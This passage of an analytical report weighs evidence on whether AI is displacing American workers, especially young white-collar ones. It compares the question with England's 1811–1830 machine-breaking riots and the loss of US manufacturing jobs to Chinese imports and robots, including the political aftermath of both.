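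The November 2026 version of Meng and Chen's paper makes it harder to dismiss the slump as an explanation. Using government data on industries, they compared how young workers fared in exposed industries and elsewhere, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. By the end of 2025, young workers had lost about 16% on this measure. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for that of 2008–2009. Generative AI did not exist in either period, so a fall like this does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

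In the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, but this time their employment seems to have held up. Unemployment also hasn't surged as it did then, and has stayed below 5% since September 2021. Meng and Chen conclude that the data neither link the recent decline to AI nor rule out a link.

### Evidence from outside ADP

ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the sample may not represent the country. By 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in ADP's records but 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error on the smaller figure includes zero. In professional services, information and finance, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 points in one and 21 in the other. The results differ most in education, health care and public administration,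 partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The decline among young white-collar workers looks real, but it would be rash to apply the 19% figure to the whole economy.

Several studies find little or no effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two, one Danish and one American, that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. These findings are compatible with the ADP results, since workers aged 22 to 25 made up only about 7% of the sample. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard challenges the ADP results more directly. Meng and Chen report that it found no decline among early-career workers specific to workplaces adopting AI.

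ADP conceals the names of firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot tell which ones use AI. Studies of adoption avoid this problem, but their results conflict. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower hiring of junior staff at American firms that adopted AI, while Baird and colleagues found that firms adopting the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Like the ADP work, these studies are not experiments, and firms that adopted early may already have been growing faster or cutting costs.

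*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the ADP study, describes its results as patterns and says it cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause. AI probably explains some of the decline, particularly since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### The national figures

The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Unemployment could fall despite the job losses because the labor force (people working or looking for work) shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year, as Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Economists quoted in *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) say the economy may need almost no new jobs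 to keep unemployment steady because so few new workers are arriving.

The low unemployment rate is good evidence against mass displacement, since millions of newly laid-off workers would raise it. But it is a poor measure of how many young people are struggling to start a career, because a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who stops looking leaves the labor force, which lowers the rate.

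Job openings give a more encouraging picture of white-collar work. Irwin (2026) noted in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that openings stood at 7.7 million in October, led by finance and professional services, which many people consider vulnerable to AI. But hires barely changed, at 5.4 million, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The totals also don't show how many of the openings were for beginners.

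### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). American employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October 2026, according to the official figure in Carter's *Job Market* (2026). On average, then, companies have blamed AI for about one layoff in 300.

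Cuts have increased recently, which the average doesn't show. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, keeps a similar count of announced cuts. According to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), the firm had counted 214,218 since 2023 by the end of November, 142,393 of them in 2026.

| | Cuts blamed on AI, per month | Share of October's 1.567 million layoffs |
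|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs average, May 2023 to October 2026 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| Challenger average, January to November 2026 | 12,900 | 0.8% |
| Challenger, May 2026 (the record) | 38,579 | 2.5% |
| Challenger, October 2026 | 1,265 | 0.1% |
| Challenger, November 2026 | 20,992 | 1.3% |

Challenger's percentages sound much larger in the news because the firm compares AI cuts only with other announced cuts, and most layoffs are never announced that way. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, so AI's share was 28%. Some announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30% by 2030.

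The count rose more than sixteenfold between October and November. The jump mostly reflects which companies made announcements and what reasons they gave, since AI's ability to do people's jobs did not improve that much in a month. However, Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, pointed out in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that November's announcements came from a wider range of industries, including insurers and makers of consumer products.

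A company's stated reason can overstate the role of AI. An employer that hired too many people or lost customers would rather tell investors that it is modernizing, an excuse two executives predicted at Davos. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI when no program can yet do their work. Challenger said in April that the money for such roles was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the work, Lichtenberg reported. In one sense those workers have lost their jobs because of AI, but the technology has not displaced them. Challenger's firm and the labor-market data company Lightcast sensibly recommend checking whether the company can name the work that AI will change, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

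The count also misses jobs that employers never fill. Suppose a call center has 100 agents, 20 of whom quit in a year, and a chatbot takes over enough calls that the manager replaces none of them. The center has lost a fifth of its jobs, but the count includes none of them because the center announced no layoffs. Goldman's economists tried to estimate such losses with a model, and in June they put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. This is more than twice the average number of layoffs in their count, though it depends on the model's assumptions. In August they described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. The main areas affected are marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology work.

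### Who is being replaced

So far, the condition in Shuler's warning has not been met for most American workers. Few employers are using AI to put people "out on the street", and experienced workers in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs. This could change quickly in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, and that he expects AI to displace about one worker in 11.

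The condition comes closest to being true for two groups. One is the thousands of people a month who do lose jobs to AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found those aged 35 and over were suffering most and that finding new work took about five weeks longer. Five extra weeks is a serious problem for a household without savings, but it also means many of these workers do find another job.

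The other group is young people who would once have started out in programming or customer service. In the ADP sample, the shortfall is roughly 40,000 jobs among 4.6 million workers, or just under 1%, and AI is probably responsible for only part of it. Nobody has thrown these young people out of work, so Shuler's words don't fit them very well. Yet they have less of a path forward than JPMorgan's displaced staff, because notice, severance pay and offers of another position go to people who already have a job.

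Many of them have evidently found work in less exposed occupations, but the study does not establish whether those jobs offer a path to advancement. Unions are not well placed to help because they bargain for people already on the payroll. Meng and Chen point out that restricting recruitment can protect existing staff while reducing opportunities for outsiders. If a union won a promise of no layoffs, an employer could still save on wages by hiring fewer beginners.

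## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1830

In England, textile workers known as Luddites attacked labor-saving machines between 1811 and 1816, and farm laborers across much of the south and east rioted against such machines in 1830. The farm riots are the better test of Shuler's warning because detailed records let researchers compare parishes that had riots with parishes that did not.

### The Luddites

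The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 among framework knitters, who earned their living making stockings on hand-operated frames. The stocking frame was by then more than two centuries old. The knitters objected to employers who cut their pay, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and sold cheap stockings cut from wide cloth and stitched together. These stockings soon fell apart and gave the whole trade a bad name. The knitters often broke the frames of these employers and spared those of others.

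In the north, the conflict was more directly about machines. Yorkshire's croppers, skilled men who finished woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames that did the same work with far fewer people. In Lancashire, crowds that included handloom weavers attacked mills that used power looms, at a time when food was also very expensive.

Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offense in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected districts. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Scattered attacks continued until 1816, but the Luddites did not stop mechanization, and the croppers' trade soon disappeared.

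### Threshing and winter work

Threshing means beating harvested grain to separate it from the straw and husks. Before machines, farmers employed teams of men to do this with flails all winter, according to Macdonald's *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine*. The work was dirty and exhausting, but there was little else to do on a grain farm between autumn and spring. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) cites an estimate that threshing provided up to half of a laborer's winter income.

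Andrew Meikle, a Scottish engineer, built the first effective threshing machine in 1786. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. Fifteen men who needed 20 weeks to thresh a harvest by hand could finish in four weeks with a horse-driven machine. Farmers also gave some of the remaining work to women and boys, whom they could pay less. The machines created no skilled jobs for the men they displaced.

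Those men could apply for poor relief, which each parish paid for by taxing local property. Many southern parishes topped up low wages according to the price of bread and the size of the family. This kept people alive, but it also allowed farmers to pay less, since the parish made up part of the difference. A laborer could generally claim only in the parish where he had legal settlement, so it was risky to leave a place with too little work and look for it elsewhere. Relief also became "ever more meagre and grudging" as the rural population grew, according to *Captain Swing*, a review of research on the riots (Randall, 2009).

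### The Swing riots

The riots began in Kent in August 1830, after a poor harvest in 1829, and peaked in November. People named them after Captain Swing, the imaginary avenger whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers and clergymen. The rioters wanted higher wages, more work, and an end to parishes using poor relief to subsidize wages, according to Aidt and Leon-Ablan's *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (2021).

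The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé listed 1,475 incidents in their 1969 book on the riots. Local historians later found more than twice as many, and Randall gives both figures.

| Type of incident | Hobsbawm and Rudé, 1969 | Local historians, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Arson | 316 | 1,292 |
| Breaking threshing machines | 390 | 539 |
| Wage riots | 162 | 284 |
| Threatening letters | 99 | 272 |
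| Robbery | 219 | 252 |
| All incidents, including other types | 1,475 | 3,283 |

Machine-breaking is the most common type of incident in the 1969 list, but it accounts for only one in six incidents in the later list, far behind arson. A laborer who burned a haystack may still have been angry about a machine, but also about his wages or his treatment by the parish. The riots were a revolt over rural poverty in which machines were one major grievance.

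A new government took office in November, sent in troops and set up a special commission to try rioters. Courts passed 252 death sentences. In the end the state executed 19 people and transported 481 to Australia, a heavier punishment than it had imposed on the Luddites.

Yet the rioters had some success against the machines. Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded that threshing machines "did not return on the old scale" and called the laborers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. The abstract of an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. The published article omits this claim, which therefore deserves less weight than the article's main results.

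### Did the machines cause the riots?

Nobody at the time kept a list of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth made one by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Most either offered a farm with a machine for sale or rent, or named a manufacturer's customers. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture, then matched the results to records of riots in 9,674 parishes.

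Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded threshing machine and in 26.1% of those with one. But only about 5% of parishes had a recorded machine, so roughly nine in ten parishes with riots had no recorded machine. Many of them must have had machines that were never advertised, because rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had published advertisements mentioning one. Some parishes with machines were therefore counted as having none, which probably makes the true difference in riot rates larger than these figures suggest.

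The comparison does not establish that machines caused riots, because large commercial farms might have both bought more machines and treated their laborers worse. It could also understate the effect of machines if farmers who feared their laborers avoided buying them.

Fear of riots could have affected where farmers bought threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth used soil type to test whether the machines caused riots. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and it was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Clay should therefore have discouraged farmers from buying the machines, and fear of riots could not have affected where the clay was. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and about half as many riots. Heavy soil had no clear relationship with population density, spending on poor relief,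 the share of land under cereals or unrest before 1830. This is good evidence that machines helped to cause the riots.

The soil method is weaker evidence of how many riots the machines caused. It associates each recorded machine with 6.4 extra riots, while a simple comparison, adjusted for other differences between parishes, gives about 0.4. Caprettini and Voth recorded about 600 machines, which at the higher rate would have caused more than 3,800 riots, but their data contain only about 3,000. They attribute the higher estimate partly to unrecorded machines, so that each recorded machine represents several. That would reduce the effect of each machine, but not the total. The margin of error extends down to about three riots per machine, which would account for nearly two-thirds of all the riots, so the result isn't impossible. But soil may also have affected unrest in other ways. For instance,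 even without machines, wheat farms might have had less winter work than farms with more livestock, which needed people all year.

Riots also spread from one parish to another. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that this spread more than tripled the direct effect of changes in local conditions. Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, estimated that one riot nearby raised the number of riots in a parish by more than 50%. News of the riots traveled through personal contact and at fairs, while newspapers and coach routes made no detectable difference. A machine in one village could lead to riots in several villages without machines, and some of the laborers who joined in had probably lost no work to a machine.

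### Other work and common land

Shuler's warning was about workers with "no path forward", and Caprettini and Voth provide the closest historical test of that condition. They split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers, at about 74 kilometers. In the nearer half, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong. They suggest that displaced laborers there could leave for the towns, while those farther away had fewer alternatives to protesting.

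Many laborers had once kept a cow or a few sheep on common land, until landowners enclosed it, turning it into private fields. Machines were also much less strongly associated with riots in districts with less enclosure, where more families may still have had something besides wages to live on.

Both results support Shuler's condition, but Caprettini and Voth call them only "suggestive". The soil method does not work well on half the sample, so these comparisons are simple correlations. Parishes near industry differed in other ways, and competition from factories may already have pushed up farm wages there. Machines were still associated with more riots even in the half of parishes nearer to industry.

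By 1815 threshing machines were standard on most large grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland, according to Collins in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*. They were much scarcer in the south, as Macdonald also found, yet most of the riots happened there. Mechanization alone did not produce a revolt. Northern farmers had to compete with mines and mills for labor, so a machine there often did work that the farmer would have struggled to find people to do. In the south, where too many people were already looking for winter work, the same machine put men on poor relief.

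Drawing on the study, Voth argued in an article published by the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more important it becomes to have a system that keeps people from losing too much. This is sensible advice, but the study does not test it. Caprettini and Voth looked at nearby jobs and common land, and they say they lacked the data to account for discontent with poor relief. Their results are better evidence for the value of other work than of income support.

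### Riots and the 1831 election

The riots failed as an uprising, but they may have helped change how Britain chose its Parliament. In 1830 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and large industrial cities such as Manchester had no MPs of their own. The Whigs, who took power that November under Earl Grey, favored limited reform, and the Tories opposed it. Grey told the House of Lords at the height of the riots that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His reform bill passed a crucial vote in the Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. He then called an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform.

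Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the counts with the election results. After accounting for earlier Whig support and other local differences, they found that each additional riot raised the share of seats the Whigs and their Radical allies won by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points. The Whigs and Radicals' actual share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, so the riots would explain about a third of the increase, although Aidt and Franck put it at half.

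Their other methods give larger effects. Constituencies with more than one riot nearby elected about 14 points more Whigs than similar constituencies with one or none. Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using walking time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they place the first riots, because the unrest spread outward along the roads. This gives 2.5 points per riot, or 24 points for the average constituency, which is more than the entire increase. Distance from Kent may have been related to voting for reasons other than the riots, so the smaller estimates are more believable.

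Two checks strengthen the main result. The number of riots near a constituency was unrelated to how it had voted in 1830, before most of the riots. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away also had no significant effect, which makes sense if voters were reacting to violence they had seen or heard about from neighbors.

To explain why frightened property owners would vote to share power, Aidt and Franck draw on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A government facing a revolt can promise higher wages or more relief, but it can break the promise once the crowds have gone home. The right to vote is harder to take back, so offering it is a more convincing way to head off a revolution. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that credible threats of revolution also brought early reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century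 Europe and in Africa.

The 1832 Reform Act fits this theory only loosely, because the people who rioted did not get the vote, which went mainly to middle-class householders and better-off tenant farmers. Aidt and Franck think voters hoped to win over middle-class reformers who might otherwise have used the laborers' anger to start a revolution. Two years later, the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law intended to deny relief to able-bodied people outside the workhouse. The riots may have contributed to a reform that left the laborers with fewer options than before.

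### Objections to the election study

*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a later paper by Aidt and Franck, makes it harder to credit the riots with the reform as a whole. It examines how members of Parliament voted on the bill in March 1831, before the election. Rural unrest had no detectable influence on their votes. Urban violence had some, but petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more. This finding and the earlier one can both be right, since most members did not live in the constituencies they represented and had less reason than local voters to fear arson.

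The 2015 study also assumes that the riots were not an organized political movement. If reformers had stirred them up, riots would have been more common in places that already leaned toward the Whigs, and might not have changed anyone's vote. Aidt and colleagues later found that local activists did help to spread the unrest, measuring political organization by the number of petitions a place had sent to Parliament. But the 2015 study had already accounted for petitions about reform, and doing so made the estimated effect of the riots slightly larger, so this objection does not overturn its result.

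Both the election study and Caprettini and Voth's work depend on counts of riots. Randall cites the historian Roger Wells's warning that the sources are incomplete, often deliberately. Single labels such as "robbery" or "wage riot" can also hide how an event changed as farmers resisted or more people joined in. These errors would matter most if some areas reported their riots more fully than others.

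The Whig leaders already wanted reform, and the 1830 revolutions in France and Belgium had alarmed the British elite. Aidt and Franck believe that reform would have come without the riots, but not in 1832.

### Comparing farm laborers with workers today

The farm laborers were much closer to destitution than most people AI might displace. Threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, and machines removed much of that income from whole districts at once. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with more recent technologies, which displaced smaller groups more gradually and often created skilled jobs. AI has so far caused nothing comparable in the United States. The sudden collapse of a whole occupation, as in Dimon's example of truck drivers, would be a closer parallel.

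The laborers also could not vote, whereas most displaced Americans can punish a government at the polls. This makes riots less likely today and a political reaction more likely. It also gives lawmakers a reason to help displaced workers directly, a reason the Parliament of 1832 did not have.

Farm laborers also had no union to bargain through in 1830, although Parliament had lifted its general ban on unions in 1824. When six men from Tolpuddle in Dorset tried to form one, a court sentenced them in 1834 to seven years' transportation for administering a secret oath. The crowds that marched from farm to farm used threats to demand the higher wages that a union might have negotiated. American workers have a legal right to organize, but for the great majority, who have no union, collective bargaining is mostly unavailable in practice.

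## The loss of US manufacturing jobs

At the end of the Davos panel, Shuler said the loss of American manufacturing "hollowed out the industrial Midwest, and left workers behind", according to Digital Watch's transcript. That loss is a closer parallel to AI than the English riots are, because the people it affected could vote and claim benefits.

From 1970 to 2000, US factories employed between 16.8 and 19.6 million people, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Employment then fell by a third, from 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The recession of 2007–2009 accounts for less than half of this loss. *The Role of Manufacturing in a Jobs Recovery*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports 3.4 million losses in the seven years before the recession and 2.3 million during it. The decline also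 began before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The Congressional Budget Office found that factories lost 700,000 jobs between 1998 and the start of the 2001 recession.

Manufacturers had regained 1.3 million jobs by 2019, but often in different industries. The Economic Innovation Group (2024) reported that textile and clothing firms had lost more than 70% of their workers by 2022. According to Rainey, investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026. But in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, Chinn (2026) sees very little recovery in blue-collar factory work.

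### Imports or automation

Manufacturing productivity rose by 56% in the 1990s and 61% in the 2000s, yet employment held roughly steady in the first decade and collapsed in the second. ITIF (2013), a technology policy think tank, pointed out that this pattern is hard to explain by automation, which many commentators blamed for the job losses because factories kept raising output per worker.

The difference must come from how much American factories sold. If productivity rises by 61%, output has to rise by 61% to keep everyone employed. Employment fell by about 32% between 2000 and 2009, which implies that output grew by only 10%. In the 1990s, output must have grown by roughly half. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because 2009 was the bottom of a deep recession, but steady automation cannot by itself explain a sudden collapse in employment.

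Imports from China are the best-studied reason sales failed to keep up. Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of US spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) measured the damage by comparing 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where most people both live and work.

They divided the growth in Chinese imports in each industry among these areas according to each area's share of the industry's workers. Suppose furniture imports rise by $1 billion and an area has 5% of the country's furniture workers. Its share of the increase is $50 million. If the area has 50,000 workers in all industries, its exposure has risen by $1,000 per worker. Another area might have just as many factories but little exposure, because its factories make things that China does not export.

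Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which helps local factories and would hide the damage from Chinese imports. Autor and his coauthors therefore predicted each area's exposure from Chinese exports to other rich countries, such as Germany and Japan. A surge in those countries probably reflects changes in China rather than American demand. The method would fail if demand for the same goods rose in all rich countries at once, as may have happened with computers and building materials. Leaving out either group of products changed the main estimate only modestly.

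### Jobs, wages and benefits

For each additional $1,000 of exposure per worker over a decade, the number of manufacturing workers in an area fell by about 4.2%. Other local employers did not make up the difference, and there was little sign of people moving away. The number of unemployed people rose by 4.9%, and the number neither working nor looking for work rose by 2.1%. The share of adults in work fell by 1.1 percentage points among those who had never been to college and by 0.4 points among those who had.

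Average weekly earnings fell by about 0.8%, but the fall was in jobs outside manufacturing. Shops and other local businesses had fewer customers and more job applicants, so pay fell even for people whose own jobs had nothing to do with China. Factory workers who kept their jobs had no measurable pay cut, perhaps because the lowest-paid had already gone.

Government benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income. For each $1,000 increase in exposure per worker, wages and salaries fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, while benefits of all kinds rose by $58 per resident. The actual effects were larger because average exposure rose by $1,140 per worker in the 1990s and by another $1,839 from 2000 to 2007.

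Estimates of the number of jobs lost nationally to Chinese imports vary widely. If the local results apply to the whole country, Chinese imports explain 55% of the fall in manufacturing's share of the adult population between 2000 and 2007. Autor and colleagues preferred 26%, or 982,000 jobs, which counts only import growth caused by changes in China. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2013) covers the wider economy, including factories' suppliers. The version published in 2016 put the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

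Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects* attributes a higher share of manufacturing job losses to trade with China, 59.3% from 2001 to 2019. AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that this trade may have eliminated far fewer manufacturing jobs than people think, or even added some. The critique has some force because comparing areas shows only that places more exposed to Chinese imports did worse than others. The comparison would miss any benefit to factories everywhere from cheap Chinese parts. This casts much more doubt on the national total than on the finding that exposed places suffered.

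### Robots

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied a similar method to industrial robots in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. There are about 1,700 adults for every thousand workers, so each robot eliminates a little over three jobs. American industry added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which implies a loss of around 400,000 jobs. That is less than half the cautious estimate of jobs lost to Chinese imports from 2000 to 2007 alone.

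But robots are only one kind of automation. *The China Syndrome* also found that manufacturing shrank more in areas with many routine jobs, which follow set procedures that a computer can often take over. This was true even among areas with the same exposure to China. Robots also fit Shuler's remark about the Midwest better than imports do, because they are most common in car factories. Many of the places that imports hit hardest were in the South and made furniture or textiles.

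Germany may be a partial answer to Shuler's question about a transition that went well. It used far more robots per worker than the United States, yet Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that robots had not reduced total employment in the affected areas. Existing workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in different roles. Young people lost out, because factories hired fewer of them. The payroll data on AI show a similar pattern so far, with fewer hires and no wave of layoffs.

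### Places recovered before workers did

China's share of the American market leveled off around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the areas most exposed to Chinese imports were still behind in 2019. It estimated that other work replaced only about 14 of every 100 manufacturing jobs lost to imports.

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) then followed individual workers through government records from 2000 to 2019. The table gives their estimates for an area one standard deviation more exposed than average. The first three rows are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000, and the last is in percentage points.

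| Effect of higher exposure | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Share of adults in work | −1.36 | −0.98 |

By 2019 the exposed places had gained more jobs than other places, but a smaller share of their adults were working. This is possible because their populations also grew faster. If an area with 1,000 adults and 700 jobs gains 21 jobs and 50 adults, its employment rate falls from 70% to about 69%. The estimate for 2019 is fairly imprecise, so the gap in employment rates may have closed by then.

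The new jobs were mostly in health care, education, shops and restaurants, and tended to pay less. Many went to people who had been children in 2000 or had recently immigrated. Most of the rebound came after 2014, when a factory worker who had been 50 in 2000 was at least 64.

By 2010, the original factory workers' employment rate was about one percentage point lower in the more exposed areas, and the gap had mostly closed by 2019. But they were more likely to be working outside manufacturing, often in industries that paid less, and those who had initially earned the least fared worst. They also became less likely to take a job in another area, though economists had expected them to move to where the work was. Shuler's phrase "left workers behind" is a fair description, especially of the first decade.

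### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The federal government helped some of these workers through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 and expanded in 1974. A union, an employer or a group of workers could petition the Department of Labor for this help. The department had to find that foreign trade had contributed importantly to the layoffs, so people who had lost their jobs to robots did not qualify. Eligible workers could get retraining, income support after their ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, and help with moving costs. Some of those aged 50 or over who took lower-paid jobs could also get wage insurance, which paid half the difference in wages, up to a limit.

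Trade Adjustment Assistance paid out about $2 per American in 2007, while federal disability insurance paid about $300, according to Autor and colleagues. For every $1,000 of additional exposure to Chinese imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance rose by 23 cents per resident and disability insurance by $8.40. About one in ten people who lost work because of imports went on to receive disability insurance, and most recipients keep it until they retire or die. Disability insurance, which requires recipients to prove they cannot work, was thus the main long-term support for these people.

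Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance differ on whether it raised earnings. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica found that participants were earning less than similar displaced workers four years after losing their jobs. But the people who signed up may have had worse prospects in ways the researchers could not measure.

Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) avoids this problem by using the fact that some government investigators approved more petitions than others, so whether a group of workers got help was partly luck. Those whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Hyman and colleagues later found that wage insurance got people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings. These studies are better designed than the 2012 comparison, and they suggest that the program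 was more useful than its reputation, which Dimon's interviewer echoed in calling it "incredibly poorly done."

The Department of Labor's authority to approve new groups of workers lapsed on 1 July 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. Displaced workers can still use unemployment insurance and general job training. When Autor and colleagues published their 2021 paper, Hanson suggested bigger unemployment benefits or tax credits in places that suffer such a shock, along with training designed for the local economy. This help would not require proof of whether a worker had lost a job to imports or to machines.

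### Elections and private hardship

No uprising followed the loss of these jobs. The best-known American protest over trade, which the AFL-CIO joined in Seattle in 1999, came before most of the losses. Much of the response was in people's private lives. Autor and colleagues cite research that found larger increases in poverty, single parenthood and deaths related to drugs and alcohol in areas more exposed to Chinese imports.

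The public responded mainly through elections. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that areas exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and shifted toward the Republican candidate in presidential elections. Exposed areas with a white majority tended to elect conservative Republicans, while those with a nonwhite majority tended to elect liberal Democrats. In a separate note on 2016, the same economists calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as much.

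In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen similarly estimated that Clinton would have won those three states if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. Donald Trump won each of them by less than one percentage point, so almost any small effect could have changed the result. Neither calculation means that imports or robots were the main reason people voted for him.

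Industrial areas might also have been turning Republican regardless of job losses, because of race, religion or education, which researchers can account for only imperfectly. Autor and his coauthors call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Results for whole areas also cannot show that the people who lost their jobs were the ones who changed their votes.

In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig addressed this last problem by studying individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured exposure by predicting what job each person would probably have held before robots spread and how easily a machine could do it, because automation might already have pushed people into different work. They reported that more exposed people were more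 likely to support the radical right. This finding is more direct than the American ones, but it depends on predicted jobs rather than observed layoffs.

These votes did not bring the jobs back. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by Autor and other colleagues, found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had not raised employment in the industries they protected. Residents of places with more of those industries still became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. Voters may have valued a government that seemed to be on their side even when it did little for their incomes.

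### Telling people about automation

Survey experiments suggest that warnings alone have little effect on people's politics. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

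Anil Menon and Zhang ran a similar experiment about AI in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They told some Americans that experts expected AI capable of transforming the economy by 2026, and told others 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people somewhat more worried about losing jobs, but did not noticeably increase support for retraining or a universal basic income.

These experiments are weak evidence about what people would do after an actual layoff, because participants only read a short text and didn't lose any income. But they are some evidence that speeches like Shuler's won't cause a political upheaval before many people have lost work.

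### "Our next NAFTA"

Union leaders already compare AI with trade. Lorena Gonzalez, co-chair of the AFL-CIO's task force on AI, said in 2025 that "we cannot allow AI and technology to be our next NAFTA", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*. Unions blame NAFTA, the North American Free Trade Agreement that took effect in 1994, for the loss of factory jobs to Mexico. The comparison has spread beyond unions. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026), a candidate for Congress, applied it to proposals for a federal law that would override state rules on AI. He wrote that voters had asked him about AI at every event in the first week of his campaign.

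The economic evidence on NAFTA is less settled than the evidence on China. Autor and colleagues could not separate the effect of Mexican and Central American imports from that of Chinese imports, because the same areas were exposed to both. A more recent study by Jiwon Choi and colleagues, *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (2024), found large and lasting job losses in the counties most vulnerable to NAFTA. Those counties had historically voted Democratic, but they turned against the party after President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, secured the agreement's passage, even though most House Democrats had voted against it. By 2000, most of their votes in House elections were going to Republicans.

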